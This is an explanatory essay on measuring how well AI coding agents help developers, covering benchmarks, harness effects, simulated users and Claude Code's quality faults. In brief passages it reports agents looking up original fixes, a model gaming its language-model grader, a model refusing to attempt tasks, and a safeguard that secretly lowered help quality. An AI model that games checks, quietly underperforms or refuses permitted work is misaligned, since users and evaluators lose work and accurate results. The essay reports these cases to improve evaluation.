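An agent could avoid many corrections by asking a question first. In the invoice example, the developer might need a minute to answer a question about drafts, while a wrong guess wastes nine minutes. Asking therefore saves time on average if the agent has more than a one-in-nine chance of guessing wrong and the developer is there to answer.

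*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents recognize such situations. It used 300 tasks, half of them software changes and half database queries, with three to five gaps inserted in each. At each gap, information was missing, ambiguous or contradictory. The agent could ask a simulated human any number of questions, but the simulated human answered only those about the gaps.

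When given all the information, four leading models from early 2026 solved 67% to 85% of the software tasks in at least one of three attempts. When they had to ask for missing information, they solved 1% to 9%. This drop looks worse than it is because an agent must resolve every gap in the information to pass. The models found only 24% to 36% of the gaps in the software tasks. If an agent has an independent 35% chance of finding each of four gaps, its chance of finding all four is 0.35⁴, or 1.5%. At 80% per gap, it would be 41%.

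To discourage agents from asking about everything, Trinh and colleagues also score the questions themselves:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the agent's questions that were about a real gap, and recall is the share of gaps it asked about. An agent that finds four of five gaps with 50 questions, of which four are relevant, has a recall of 80% but a precision of 8%, so its Ask-F1 is only 14.5%.

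Two models that score the same with full information can differ greatly at asking for missing information. GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 both solved 86.0% of the database tasks with full information, but when they had to ask for it, GPT-5.3-Codex solved 5.3% and GPT-5.4 solved 17.3%. But GPT-5.4 did not have this advantage on the software tasks.

HiL-Bench is designed to leave out details that nobody could guess, so it overstates how often an agent needs to ask. Many gaps in real requests have an obvious answer, and users may prefer a quick guess they can correct. But the agents in SWE-chat asked so rarely, and their users pushed back so often, that a few more questions would probably help.

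Training can teach models to ask better questions. Trinh and colleagues gave a smaller model a reward of 0.3 for each relevant question and a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, plus a final reward based on the share of gaps it found. The model then asked better questions and solved more tasks. Training on either database queries or software tasks also improved its questions on the other.

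### Do the rankings change?

SWE-Together and SWE-Interact both put Opus 4.8 first and GPT-5.5 second, so the usual ranking largely holds in conversation. *UserSWE* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a Tencent benchmark with newer models, found more changes in the ranking. It gave agents 72 bug-fixing tasks and ran the tests after every turn to measure how many tasks each agent had solved by that point in the conversation. It also tested the top four agents on 42 ordinary tasks with complete descriptions.

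| | Ordinary tasks | After 1 turn | After 2 | After 4 | After 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 78.6% | 31.9% | 47.2% | 66.7% | 76.4% |
| Opus 5 | 64.3% | 25.0% | 56.9% | 76.4% | 80.6% |
| GPT-6-Astra | 61.9% | 12.5% | 38.9% | 70.8% | 81.9% |
| Grok-4.6 | 59.5% | 18.1% | 43.1% | 66.7% | 80.6% |

The final ranking means little, because only four tasks separate first place from last and Fable 5.1 lost some tasks by refusing to attempt them. The loss of its early lead is more informative. Fable 5.1 was 19 points ahead of GPT-6-Astra after the first turn, a gap that chance would not easily explain, but the gap had disappeared by the eighth turn.

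For a user who is willing to keep talking, the better model therefore mostly saves messages. Fable 5.1 used an average of 3.14 turns per task and GPT-6-Astra used 3.44, counting turns that didn't change any code as half. The better model led by almost 17 points on ordinary tasks but saved only about a third of a turn. That could still be valuable if each turn means ten minutes of waiting and reading, but it wouldn't show up in a count of merged pull requests.

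### Are simulated users too easy to please?

All these results depend on how well a language model simulates a developer. In SWE-Together, people saw pairs of conversations, one with the real user and one with the simulated user, and picked the simulated one as real 46% of the time, close to the 50% expected if they couldn't tell the difference. But a simulated message can sound human even if a real person would have sent it earlier, or would have lost patience and given up.

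*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares behavior more directly, though on customer-service tasks instead of coding. In the study, 31 simulated users and 451 people worked through the same 165 tasks. The simulated users were more cooperative, gave more information at the start and pushed back less when things went wrong. They also often rated the agent higher than people did. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that simulated users made agents look too good on moderately difficult customer-service tasks but too weak on hard ones, so we can't assume the error always goes in the same direction.

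A simulated user who is too helpful can raise models' scores on a coding benchmark and distort the comparison between them. Tencent's researchers examined 13,530 sessions with the company's coding assistant in which the code changed, and found that only 19% opened with a clear description of the problem and a correct idea of its cause. They made their simulated user vague or wrong as often as people were in those sessions. *SWE-Journey* (2026) also bases its four types of simulated user on real interactions. When Wu, Luo and colleagues made their user clear and correct at every turn, three of the four agents they tested finished sooner. GPT-6-Astra went from 2.92 turns to 2.54, and Opus 5 only from 2.50 to 2.27.

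Even the choice of model to play the user can change which agent scores higher. In SWE-Interact, GPT-5.5 led Opus 4.8 by 25.3% to 22.7% when Opus 4.7 played the user, but Opus 4.8 led by 30.7% to 24.0% when GPT-5.5 did. Some of this reversal is chance, since each result comes from a single run of 75 tasks. Still, a small lead with one simulated user is poor evidence that real developers would get more done with the leading agent.

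Simulated users also can't do some of the things that save real developers time. The ones in SWE-Together can't stop an agent mid-turn, look at the finished page or edit a file themselves. A real developer who sees the agent start on the wrong file can interrupt it within seconds, and can correct a misspelled label faster than they could describe the mistake.

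## Why can a model do well through the API and worse in the product?

The same model can run quite differently in a benchmark than in a developer's own session. For example, Anthropic averaged five runs with the effort setting at "max" to get Fable 5's score of 80.0% on SWE-Bench Pro. Effort controls how much a model reasons before it answers or acts. In April 2026, Claude Code's default for most models was "high", two levels below "max".

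A score therefore depends on the settings as well as on the model and harness. For a subscriber, several things may differ from the company's test:

- the system prompt, which holds the product's standing instructions to the model
- the default effort
- context handling, meaning what the product keeps, shortens or deletes as a conversation grows
- the tools the model can use
- usage limits, which may push people toward a cheaper model or a lower effort
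- fallback, when the product passes a request to another model

### Three faults in Claude Code

In March 2026, Claude Code users began to complain that the agent had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the product, none of which affected the API.

The first change, on March 4, lowered Claude Code's default effort from high to medium. After Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in Claude Code in February, some users found that the model thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. Anthropic chose medium because, in its own tests, that setting was slightly less capable but much faster on most tasks. Users soon reported that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic added notices reminding them that they could choose a higher setting, but most stayed on medium. Anthropic restored the old default on April 7.

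A caching fault came next. A model's reasoning normally stays in the conversation so that the model can refer back to why it made each edit. Anthropic's servers also keep a temporary copy of the conversation, called a cache, which makes the next request cheaper and faster but expires when the user takes a long break. On March 26, Anthropic tried to make it cheaper to resume a session after an idle hour by deleting the older reasoning once. Because of a bug, the product kept deleting reasoning on every later turn. If the user sent a message while the agent was using a tool, the agent lost even the reasoning behind its current step.

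The agent kept working, but it forgot things, repeated itself and chose odd tools. The constant deletions also stopped the cache from working, which Anthropic believes is why some people used up their allowance faster than expected. Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10.

On April 16, Anthropic released Opus 4.7, which tends to be wordy, and added an instruction to Claude Code's system prompt. The instruction limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100, unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of testing had found no harm. Anthropic later ran a broader set of evaluations, removing lines from the system prompt to see what each one did, and one evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The company withdrew the instruction on April 20.

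Each change affected different users at different times, so the resulting complaints were hard to tell apart from the usual ones. At first, neither Anthropic's evaluations nor its staff's use of Claude Code reproduced the problems. Many employees used a version meant for testing new features. An unrelated experiment and a change in how the program displayed reasoning hid the caching bug even from people who tested the public version. Anthropic took more than a week to find the bug's cause.

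InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints to Three Overlapping Product Changes* describes an outside audit by Stella Laurenzo, who analysed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that Claude reasoned less and more often edited without researching first. Either lower effort or lost reasoning could produce that pattern. InfoQ also reports that one user got better results by counteracting the brevity instruction. It treats this as confirmation of Anthropic's diagnosis, but one person's impression can't confirm a 3% effect.

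### Which tests would have caught them?

An ordinary API run would have missed all three faults. The evaluator's program sets the effort level itself, so a new default in Claude Code doesn't affect the result. To measure the loss in performance, an evaluator would have to run the installed product with its default settings before and after the change. Anthropic knew about a slight loss from its own tests but misjudged how much users would mind. It could have found out by trying the new default on a small group of users first.

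A test triggers the caching bug only if it pauses for more than an hour and then continues for several more messages. A fresh run of a single task never pauses and may not last an hour. Dan and colleagues, for example, allow 50 minutes per task. Benchmarks with several messages would probably miss the bug too, because simulated users reply without long breaks. Instead of waiting, a tester could mark a session as idle, resume it, and check whether the following requests still contained the reasoning they should.

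The faulty code had passed human and automated reviews as well as several kinds of software tests. Anthropic later ran its automatic reviewer on the same change again. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it could see the related code repositories, and Opus 4.6 did not. This is only one bug, but catching it would have saved users a lot of trouble.

An API run would also have missed the brevity instruction, because it doesn't include Claude Code's system prompt. A fresh task in Claude Code includes that prompt, but a 3% loss is hard to detect. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, calculate that a comparison on 445 tasks, with one run on each side, detects a difference of about five points 80% of the time. The detectable difference shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so if Anthropic's 3% means percentage points, a test would need roughly 445 × (5/3)² ≈ 1,240 tasks to detect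 it as reliably.

Anthropic has promised to run a broad set of evaluations on each model whenever it changes the system prompt, and to introduce risky changes gradually. It also wants more of its staff to use the public version. Employees returning to a session after a break might notice another fault like the caching bug, but the announced measures don't include a specific test of interrupted sessions.

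The timing of these changes made one of Hua's upgrade comparisons slightly unfair to the new model. Anthropic had already restored the effort setting by the week before Opus 4.7 came out, and it fixed the caching bug by the second day of that week. The brevity instruction was active for about four days of the week after the release.

### How much can a harness change a score?

In *Position*, Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) argue that benchmark scores wrongly credit the model with the performance of a whole system. They list nine entries for Opus 4.6 on the leaderboard for Terminal-Bench, a command-line benchmark, with scores from 58.0% in Claude Code to 79.8% in the ForgeCode harness. This spread is about twice the gap between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 on SWE-Bench Pro. Gorinova and colleagues want leaderboards to record the exact harness and environment, and to require at least one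 comparison in which something other than the model changes.

The 22-point spread probably exaggerates how much a typical user would gain by switching products, because different organisations submitted the entries and each could adjust its harness to the benchmark. Scores also depend on how well a harness connects to the benchmark's software. Liu and Han cite a case in which one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection and 73.4% with a full one.

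Liu and Han's own experiment is better controlled. They ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, a simple harness whose only tool runs commands. They also repeated identical runs to measure how much results vary by chance. On the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, swapping the harness changed the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median, and so did rerunning the same harness. Swapping the model changed 26%. On the easier tasks, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by an average of only 0.2 points across four models.

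Some combinations of model and harness did much worse. With Qwen3.8-27B on the easier tasks, OpenCode trailed the other two harnesses by 8 to 9 points. In 34 attempts the model hit the limit on the length of a single response. Claude Code prompts the model to continue when this happens, but OpenCode didn't, and all but one of those attempts failed. Yet with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hardest tasks, OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points. Dan and colleagues also found that the harness mattered more for some models than others on their repaired SWE-Bench Pro. Two models' scores barely changed across three harnesses, while a third model, Inkling, ranged from 84.1% to 91.6%.

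How a harness handles context can matter a great deal when space is short. *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) compared two configurations of one harness, with the model limited to 20,480 tokens (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word). One configuration kept the full conversation and fully solved 43 of 169 tasks. The other shortened old tool results as space ran out, stepped in when the agent repeated itself or stalled, and fully solved 72. Anthropic's evaluations allow up to a million tokens, so a normal task today is less likely to run out of room, although a long working session still might.

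Harnesses differ more reliably in how much text they process. Liu and Han found that the most expensive harness cost three to four times as much as the cheapest with GLM-5.3-Flash, but under 10% more with Opus 5.5. Claude Code sends 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with every step, while mini-SWE-agent sends 800.

Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, report a far larger difference. They ran two models in three harnesses on 50 tasks, and OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose. That ratio is hard to believe because, by their figures, Goose used only about 750 tokens per turn with one of the models, fewer than mini-SWE-agent's instructions alone contain. Goose's count probably leaves out text that the harness sends repeatedly. Their count of idle turns is more useful to a developer, who has to wait through each one.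 OpenCode spent about two turns per task neither changing a file nor running a new command, compared with 0.2 to 0.3 for Goose.

### When the product does better

A product can also beat a plain API run, especially if its maker designed the model and the harness to work together. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) and the CORE-Bench team's post *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* both give examples. CORE-Bench tests whether agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code and data. The table combines results from these two sources and the Terminal-Bench leaderboard. "Own product" means Claude Code for Anthropic's models and Codex for GPT-5.5.

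| Model | Benchmark | General harness | Own product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.1 | CORE-Bench | 51% | about 41% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | CORE-Bench | 44% | 62% |
| Opus 4.5 | CORE-Bench | 42% | 78% |
| Opus 4.5 | SWE-Bench Pro | 45.9% | 55.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 78.2% | 83.4% |
| Fable 5 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 80.4% | 83.1% |

Opus 4.5 scored lower than the older Opus 4.1 in the CORE-Bench team's own harness, but in Claude Code it scored almost twice as high as it had in the team's harness. The team suggests that Anthropic may have tuned its newer models to Claude Code, or that the detailed instructions that helped older models may have held the newer one back. Liu and Han cite research that supports the first explanation in general. It found that models trained on recorded attempts from one harness lost as much as 29 points in another.

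A model doesn't always score higher in its maker's own harness. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Opus 4.8 scored 78.9% in Claude Code, while Anthropic measured 82.7% with mini-SWE-agent. Liu and Han found that Opus 5.5 scored about two points higher in Claude Code than in the other two harnesses on the easier tasks, with an interval of roughly zero to four points. Some published gains may also come from agents looking up the answers. In Liu and Han's early runs with web access, agents using DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the original fix in 71% of attempts. The researchers discarded those runs and cut off internet access, much as Cursor did when it sealed its test environment.

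*From Question Answering to Task Completion*, a 2026 survey, finds that the scores companies publish for their models are about 2 to 4 points higher than the best open-source harnesses achieve with the same models. It attributes the difference to better prompts, more computing power and choosing between several candidate solutions. A subscriber who gets one attempt at the default setting may not benefit from the extra computing power or the choice between solutions.

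A simple harness makes models easier to compare, but as Epoch AI points out, evaluators need products like Claude Code to measure the best current abilities, and using them makes results harder to reproduce.

### Waiting time and computing power

A higher effort setting usually improves the answer, but the benefit depends on the task. Anthropic tested Mythos 5, which has the same weights as Fable 5 but fewer safeguards, on six problems from a mathematics olympiad. Going from low effort to the second-highest setting raised its score from 98.3% to 99.8% and its token use from about 42,000 to 100,000 per attempt. When a model can already solve a problem, raising the effort mostly makes the user wait longer.

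A ranking by score can hide differences in speed and cost. In Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026), Opus 5.5 leads GPT-6 Astra by 87.64% to 87.27%, but Opus takes 6 minutes 23 seconds per test and Astra takes 4 minutes 34 seconds. Many developers would give up a third of a point to get each answer almost two minutes sooner, although Astra also costs more than twice as much per test.

The computer that runs the agent's commands also affects the score. ZenML's *Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evaluations* (2026) summarises an experiment in which Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 with six allowances of computing resources. Scores were 6 percentage points higher with the most generous allowance than with the tightest. Increasing resources to about three times the specified amount mostly prevented crashes unrelated to the model. Increasing them further helped agents solve tasks they had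 previously failed. An agent on a developer's overloaded laptop may fail at a task it can do on a test server.

Time limits had a similar effect in Anthropic's tests of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company switched Terminal-Bench harnesses because the old one ran out of time 2.7 times as often as mini-SWE-agent at one effort setting. Even with the same harness and effort, GPT-5.5 scored 81% when the leaderboard's maintainers ran it and 83% when Anthropic did. A gap that small could easily be chance. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus found in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* that scores from single runs of an unchanged setup on SWE-bench Verified varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points.

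### When another model takes over

Fable 5's safeguards pass some requests about hacking, biology and other sensitive subjects to Opus 4.8. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, this happened in 20.9% of Fable 5's runs, and Opus 4.8 then did the rest of the task. Fable 5 scored 84.3%, compared with 88.0% for Mythos 5, which doesn't have those safeguards, and 82.7% for Opus 4.8 on its own. The handoffs therefore reduced the new model's lead over Opus 4.8 from 5.3 points to 1.6.

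The loss was 3.7 points, but we would expect only 0.209 × (88.0 − 82.7) ≈ 1.1 points if the affected tasks had been typical and Opus 4.8 had done them from the start. Opus 4.8 may do worse when it takes over partway through a task, or it may be weaker at the tasks that trigger the safeguards. With 89 tasks, the extra loss could also be due to chance. On SWE-Bench Pro the two versions scored almost the same, 80.0% and 80.3%, so a developer who read only that score would not have seen the drop.

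Through the API, developers can choose whether requests that Fable 5 refuses fall back to Opus 4.8. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that when Vals AI counted refusals as failures instead of using fallback, Fable 5's overall score hardly changed, from 75.14% to 74.92%, but its score on the science test GPQA Diamond dropped from 93.18% to 55.56%. An API run without fallback can therefore be much worse than the product for people whose work triggers the safeguards.

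Users can at least see this fallback. According to thezvi, Fable 5 launched with a different safeguard that secretly limited the quality of its help with some requests about developing advanced AI. After strong protests, Anthropic replaced it with visible fallback within 48 hours. Some Claude Code users complained that the product handed subtasks to Haiku, a cheaper model, more often than they expected. InfoQ reports that they could see this only in the detailed logs.

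### Is the model weaker, or has the product changed?

A developer who suspects a decline can repeat the same request while changing one thing at a time:

| What to change | Likely cause if the results improve |
|---|---|
| Start a new session | Context handling, or clutter in the old conversation |
| Raise the effort | The default setting |
| Install an older version of the product | A change in the product |
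| Choose an older model in the same version | The new model, or a poor match with the harness |

Trying an older model isn't enough to tell whether the model or the product is at fault. In April, a developer who switched back from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.6 would still have had the brevity instruction, which affected both models. Trying an older version of the product can also be misleading, because the company may have changed something on its servers. The developer can also send the task through the API with a simple harness at the same effort setting. If the model does as well there as it used to, the product is the more likely cause.

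It also helps to confirm which model did the work. One source is the line naming the model in a Claude Code pull request description. When Hua checked 200 pull requests, that name matched the one in the commits in 96% to 99% of cases. It may not show that a subtask went to Haiku, so the detailed logs are still worth reading.

One bad session proves very little, because results vary so much between runs. Dan and colleagues suggest taking tasks that all recent systems solve and repeating them after each update to look for new failures. A team could do the same with its own past requests. Suppose it saves 20 tasks that the agent normally completes 95% of the time. Four or more failures would occur by chance in less than 2% of runs of the full set. If the success rate fell to 75%, the team would see at least four failures about 77% of the time. Twenty tasks are far too few to detect a 3% drop,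 but they can reveal a serious fault. Because the tasks stay the same, the team also knows that harder requests didn't cause the failures.

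## What could evaluators measure instead?

A team that reruns 20 saved tasks after each update can notice when its agent breaks, but can't tell whether a new model will save its developers time. Better evidence takes more effort. The easiest improvement is a sounder automated benchmark, and the most informative is an experiment that randomly assigns models to real work.

### Private tasks and error bars

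An evaluator can keep the usual benchmark format and remove its worst faults by writing tasks with unpublished solutions, keeping those solutions out of the agent's reach, and publishing the harness, settings and margin of error with the score. Arjmandi (2026) did this in *Harness or Model?* with 256 tasks, of which 179 came from the private code of Arjmandi's company and 77 were programming-contest problems published after the models' training data ended. Each run had its own virtual machine, and a program checked before each batch that the provider was serving the intended model.

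In a single run of every task, Opus 4.8 in Anthropic's harness solved 54.3% and GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's solved 58.2%. Their results differed on only 24 tasks, so the margin of error on GPT-5.5's lead of about ten tasks is almost as large as the lead. Arjmandi then ran 80 of the tasks twice with each combination of model and harness, and the margin of error for each solve rate was about ±10 points.

Published error bars can leave out the larger source of error. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 3.0* leaderboard lists a margin, harness, effort setting and cost for every entry. Opus 5 leads with 42.7% ± 1.6, where the ±1.6 presumably describes how much the score changes when the same tasks are run again. But the first release has only 74 tasks, and by the usual formula the choice of tasks alone gives a margin of about ±11 points.

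Private tasks can have faulty tests too. About 30 of Arjmandi's repository tasks depend on exact internal names, a fault that OpenAI also found in SWE-bench Verified. In addition, 51 of the 179 requests needed corrections. New tasks don't make a benchmark more like a working session. *IDE-Bench* (2026) uses eight projects that had never been online, and the DeepSWE benchmark uses original, long tasks. But DeepSWE still gives the agent one detailed request and scores one final change, as Slinko and colleagues point out.

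Scores like these predict how well a model handles unfamiliar tasks that someone has described clearly. They become easier to game each time the tasks are used, because the provider receives the text of every task an evaluator sends through its API. A company can also try several harnesses and publish only the best result.

### CursorBench

Cursor's private CursorBench uses tasks from real sessions, which are closer to what developers type. Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*, a marketing article about Cursor's use of Fable 5, describes two of the tasks. One is an error report from a crashed program followed by the single word "fix". In the other, the user blames the wrong part of the code, which tests whether the model corrects them. Epoch AI lists planning, code review and questions about the codebase among the other kinds of task.

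Cursor publishes costs and steps along with the scores. This table shows a selection from version 4.1 in December 2026. The last column divides cost by score to give the rough price of one correct result.

| Model and effort | Score | Cost per task | Steps per task | Cost ÷ score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Neon, extra high | 65.4% | $10.67 | 73 | $16.31 |
| Fable 5.2, max | 61.3% | $48.11 | 295 | $78.48 |
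| Opus 5.5, high | 54.5% | $3.87 | 64 | $7.10 |
| Fable 5.2, medium | 54.2% | $5.01 | 40 | $9.24 |
| Haiku 5.5, max | 48.4% | $1.14 | 166 | $2.36 |

Raising Fable 5.2 from its medium to its max setting adds 7.1 points, but costs almost ten times as much and takes seven times as many steps. Cursor gives no error bars and warns that small differences may mean nothing. Scores from different versions of the benchmark aren't comparable. Fable 5 scored 72.9% on an earlier version, while the later Fable 5.2 scored 61.3% on this one, after Cursor added new long tasks.

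*Tencent WorkBuddy Bench* (2026) objects to closed benchmarks of this kind because outsiders can't inspect the tasks or rule out that the vendor chose ones that favor its own agent. The objection matters for CursorBench because Cursor also sells Composer. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, Composer 2.5 came third on independent benchmarks but did better on CursorBench. Cursor may have chosen tasks that favor Composer, or it may have trained Composer for the work its users do.

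Cursor argues that CursorBench matches users' experience better than public benchmarks do, which would be the best reason to trust it. But *When You Measure a Model's Coding Ability, What Are You Actually Measuring?* (2026), a commentary, reports figures read from Cursor's own chart that conflict with this claim. GPT-5.4 scores higher than Haiku 4.5 on CursorBench (63.9 to 55.3) but does worse on the live measure (40.4 to 29.4, where lower is better). The commentary's reading of the chart may be wrong, so these figures don't refute Cursor's claim, but they don't support it either.

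### Would a maintainer merge it?

The most direct way to judge code quality is to ask maintainers, as METR did when it mixed agents' changes with human ones and hid who had written them. But this takes a new round of reviews for every new model. With a rubric, maintainers write down their criteria once, and software applies them to each model's changes.

Lu and colleagues recruited more than 20 open-source developers for FrontierCode, Cognition's benchmark. The developers spent over 40 hours on each of 150 tasks, or more than 6,000 hours in total. Some of the grading criteria are "blockers", which means the maintainer would refuse to merge a change that failed them. A change that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted percentage of criteria it meets.

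Several of the checks go beyond ordinary hidden tests:

- The grader runs the agent's own tests on the old code, where they should fail. If they pass, they don't test the change.
- It limits which files the agent may touch and how many lines it may change.
- A language model adapts the reference tests to the agent's function names, so that a good solution doesn't fail over a name.
- A language model also judges readability and style.

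In one task, the agent has to send every warning in a C++ program through a new function. Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines directly. The output is correct today, so an ordinary test would pass. But if somebody later changes where warnings go, only the first line will go to the new destination, and the maintainer counts this as a blocker.

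Opus 4.8 scored 13.4% on FrontierCode's 50 hardest tasks but 51.8% on all 150, so the reported score depends heavily on which set of tasks a company quotes. Lu and colleagues ran each model five times per effort setting and reported the score from its best setting, which slightly favors models with more settings. They also did not compare the scores with real merge decisions, so we don't know how well FrontierCode predicts those decisions.

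The task writers looked for loopholes by trying to pass with lazy or wrong solutions, and Cognition had its own agent, Devin, look for more. Version 1.1 also gives zero to runs that looked up the solution, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* page. The language-model graders are probably the weakest part of the benchmark. A model trained on such a grader's scores can learn to produce whatever the grader rewards, as the Qwen Team's model did when it wrote longer and longer web pages.

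### Matching the benchmark to the work

A benchmark of well-graded tasks can still mislead a team that mostly does something else. Slinko and colleagues propose a number for how closely a benchmark resembles real sessions, the TaskFlow Alignment Score:

TFAS = 100 × (*S*_L × *S*_T × *S*_R)^(1/3)

The three *S* values compare the lengths of sessions (L), the types of request (T) and the order in which one type follows another (R). Each is 1 − JSD(*P*, *Q*), where *P* is the distribution in users' sessions, *Q* is the distribution in the benchmark, and JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

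JSD(*P*, *Q*) = *H*(*M*) − ½(*H*(*P*) + *H*(*Q*))

*M* is the average of *P* and *Q*. *H* is entropy, −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, which measures how spread out a distribution is. The divergence is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they share no outcomes.

If requests are divided into just two types, code changes and everything else, then code changes (bug fixes and new features) make up 44.8% of messages in the longer JetBrains sessions and 93.8% of tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, for an average of 69.3%. The entropies for the sessions, the benchmark and their average are 0.992, 0.335 and 0.890, so the divergence is 0.890 − 0.664 = 0.226 and *S*_T is 0.77. If *S*_L were 0.5 and *S*_R were 0.6, the alignment score would be 100 × (0.77 × 0.5 × 0.6)^(1/3) ≈ 61. The formula multiplies the three values, so the score is zero if any of them is zero. An ordinary benchmark with one message per task therefore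 scores 0 against sessions with at least three messages.

Besides the resolve rate, evaluators could measure how often a model correctly answers questions about how a project's code works. Slinko and colleagues added such questions to SWE-Bench Pro tasks that had been split into three messages. Each question has a hidden answer and a script that proves it, and the four models answered between 69.8% and 83.0% of the questions correctly. Splitting the tasks gave a score of 59.6, which rose to 77.8 when the researchers added the questions and chose their number and position to maximise the score.

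The higher score shows only that the benchmark looks more like JetBrains sessions. The researchers didn't test whether its results predict developers' output any better. The score also doesn't measure difficulty, so an evaluator could raise it by adding easy questions that resemble those sessions. Some common requests, such as planning a change, are missing because nobody knows how to grade them automatically.

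Shayanfar and colleagues suggest a simpler comparison, in which a team measures its own completed changes in the same way as benchmark tasks. One measure is added lines as a share of all lines added or removed, so a change that adds 80 lines and removes 20 scores 0.8. A team that mostly rewrites old code will learn little from a benchmark where nearly every task scores close to 1. Shayanfar and colleagues also advise checking how much code the agent changes, because Opus 4.6's passing solutions were larger than the human ones on one benchmark and smaller on another.

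### What an accepted change costs

Once people take part, evaluators can count their minutes, their corrections and the time they spend waiting, as SWE-Together did with a simulated user. These combine into one figure:

cost per accepted change = (model cost + human minutes × pay per minute) ÷ accepted changes

Suppose an old model costs $3 per task and needs 25 minutes of a developer's attention, and the team accepts 80 of 100 changes. A new model costs $8 and needs 22 minutes, and the team accepts 84. If a developer's time costs $1.50 a minute, each accepted change costs $50.63 with the old model and $48.81 with the new one. The new model succeeds more often and needs slightly less attention, but its higher price cancels most of the savings. Waiting time counts as developer attention only if the developer can't do anything else meanwhile.

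This measure predicts a team's costs more directly than a resolve rate does, but the records behind it can be wrong. Arjmandi's logging software counted reused text the same way for every harness, although the harnesses reported it differently. This made one harness look five to eight times as expensive as it was, and Arjmandi had to correct the paper's cost conclusions. A team can catch such errors by checking its logs against the provider's bill. Arjmandi also found that 22 of 81 runs stopped by a 20-minute limit had already produced working code, so a developer would have kept waiting after the code worked.

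Fewer corrections can mean that users have given up. *How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (Chen, Malhotra et al., 2025) describes an experiment on OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, in which users sent 32% fewer messages with GPT-5 than with Claude Sonnet 4. The GPT-5 sessions also had 16% fewer uploads of code to the project and lower ratings. The cost figure can also fall if developers accept code without reading it, so a team needs to check later whether the code was any good.

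### Estimating time saved from transcripts

Minutes spent with an agent don't show how long the work would have taken without it. Since METR no longer trusts its randomised trials to measure this, METR's *Progress Report* (2026) mentions session transcripts as an alternative. METR (2026) tried this with 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven of its technical staff. For each person and day, it calculated

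time savings factor = estimated time without AI ÷ time with AI

METR measured the time with AI by counting each ten-minute window in which the person typed a message, only once even if several agents were running. For the time without AI, a language model used a shortened transcript to estimate how long an experienced engineer would need for the same work, excluding anything that failed or was abandoned. Someone who typed in six windows, or one hour, and got work estimated at four hours would have a factor of 4.

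The factors ranged from about 1.5 to 13. METR treats them as a soft upper limit on the gain in productivity, for several reasons:

- METR checked the judge against only 34 human estimates. It was typically off by a factor of two to three, and mostly too high.
- The judge tends to count a task as successful if the user leaves without complaining.
- For one employee, work they would have skipped without AI made up about 47% of the estimated time in eight pull requests.
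- The factor covers only work with the agent, and leaves out meetings and the rest of the day.

The method for counting human time probably adds another bias in the same direction. A developer who reads code for half an hour without typing can leave two time windows empty, and those minutes aren't counted. The person with the highest factor ran an average of 2.3 main agents at once, compared with 1.05 to 1.52 for the others. Running agents in parallel may have saved that person a lot of time or encouraged less valuable work.

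Some of these errors cancel when a team compares two models. If the judge doubles every estimate, factors of 5 and 6 become 10 and 12, and the second model is still 20% ahead. But they don't cancel if people use the new model for different work, and they may not cancel if it writes longer code, because the judge could then overestimate how much work it did. Epoch AI also used language models to estimate the human effort behind OpenAI's Codex project, and likewise calls the implied time saving an upper limit.

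### What happens to the code later

Evaluators can use live products to measure whether people keep the code an agent writes. Heule and Katz's *Continually improving our agent harness* describes how Cursor gives different users different versions of its harness and tracks a "Keep Rate", the share of the agent's code that remains after fixed intervals. A language model also reads each user's next message. A request for the next feature suggests that the agent succeeded, and a pasted error report suggests that it failed. Cursor used similar measures to train Composer.

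In one test, Cursor used a more expensive model to summarise long conversations, but the difference in quality was negligible, so it dropped the idea. An offline benchmark might have shown a small gain, but the company learned from the test that its users wouldn't notice one.

Persistence predicts how much rework a team will face, though a model can raise it by attempting only safe edits. Reverts, where a developer undoes a merged change, are harder to game because each one records a definite failure, but they are too rare for most teams to use. Hua found that developers undid 0.30% of pull requests. At that rate, a team would need roughly 20,000 pull requests per model to show that a new model had halved the revert rate.

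### Assigning models at random

Random assignment stops developers from saving their hardest work for the model they trust most, and hiding the model's name keeps its reputation from influencing the result. METR's pilot with Fable 5 and Opus 4.6 assigned people at random but gave everyone the same task. A company can use random assignment with its ordinary work.

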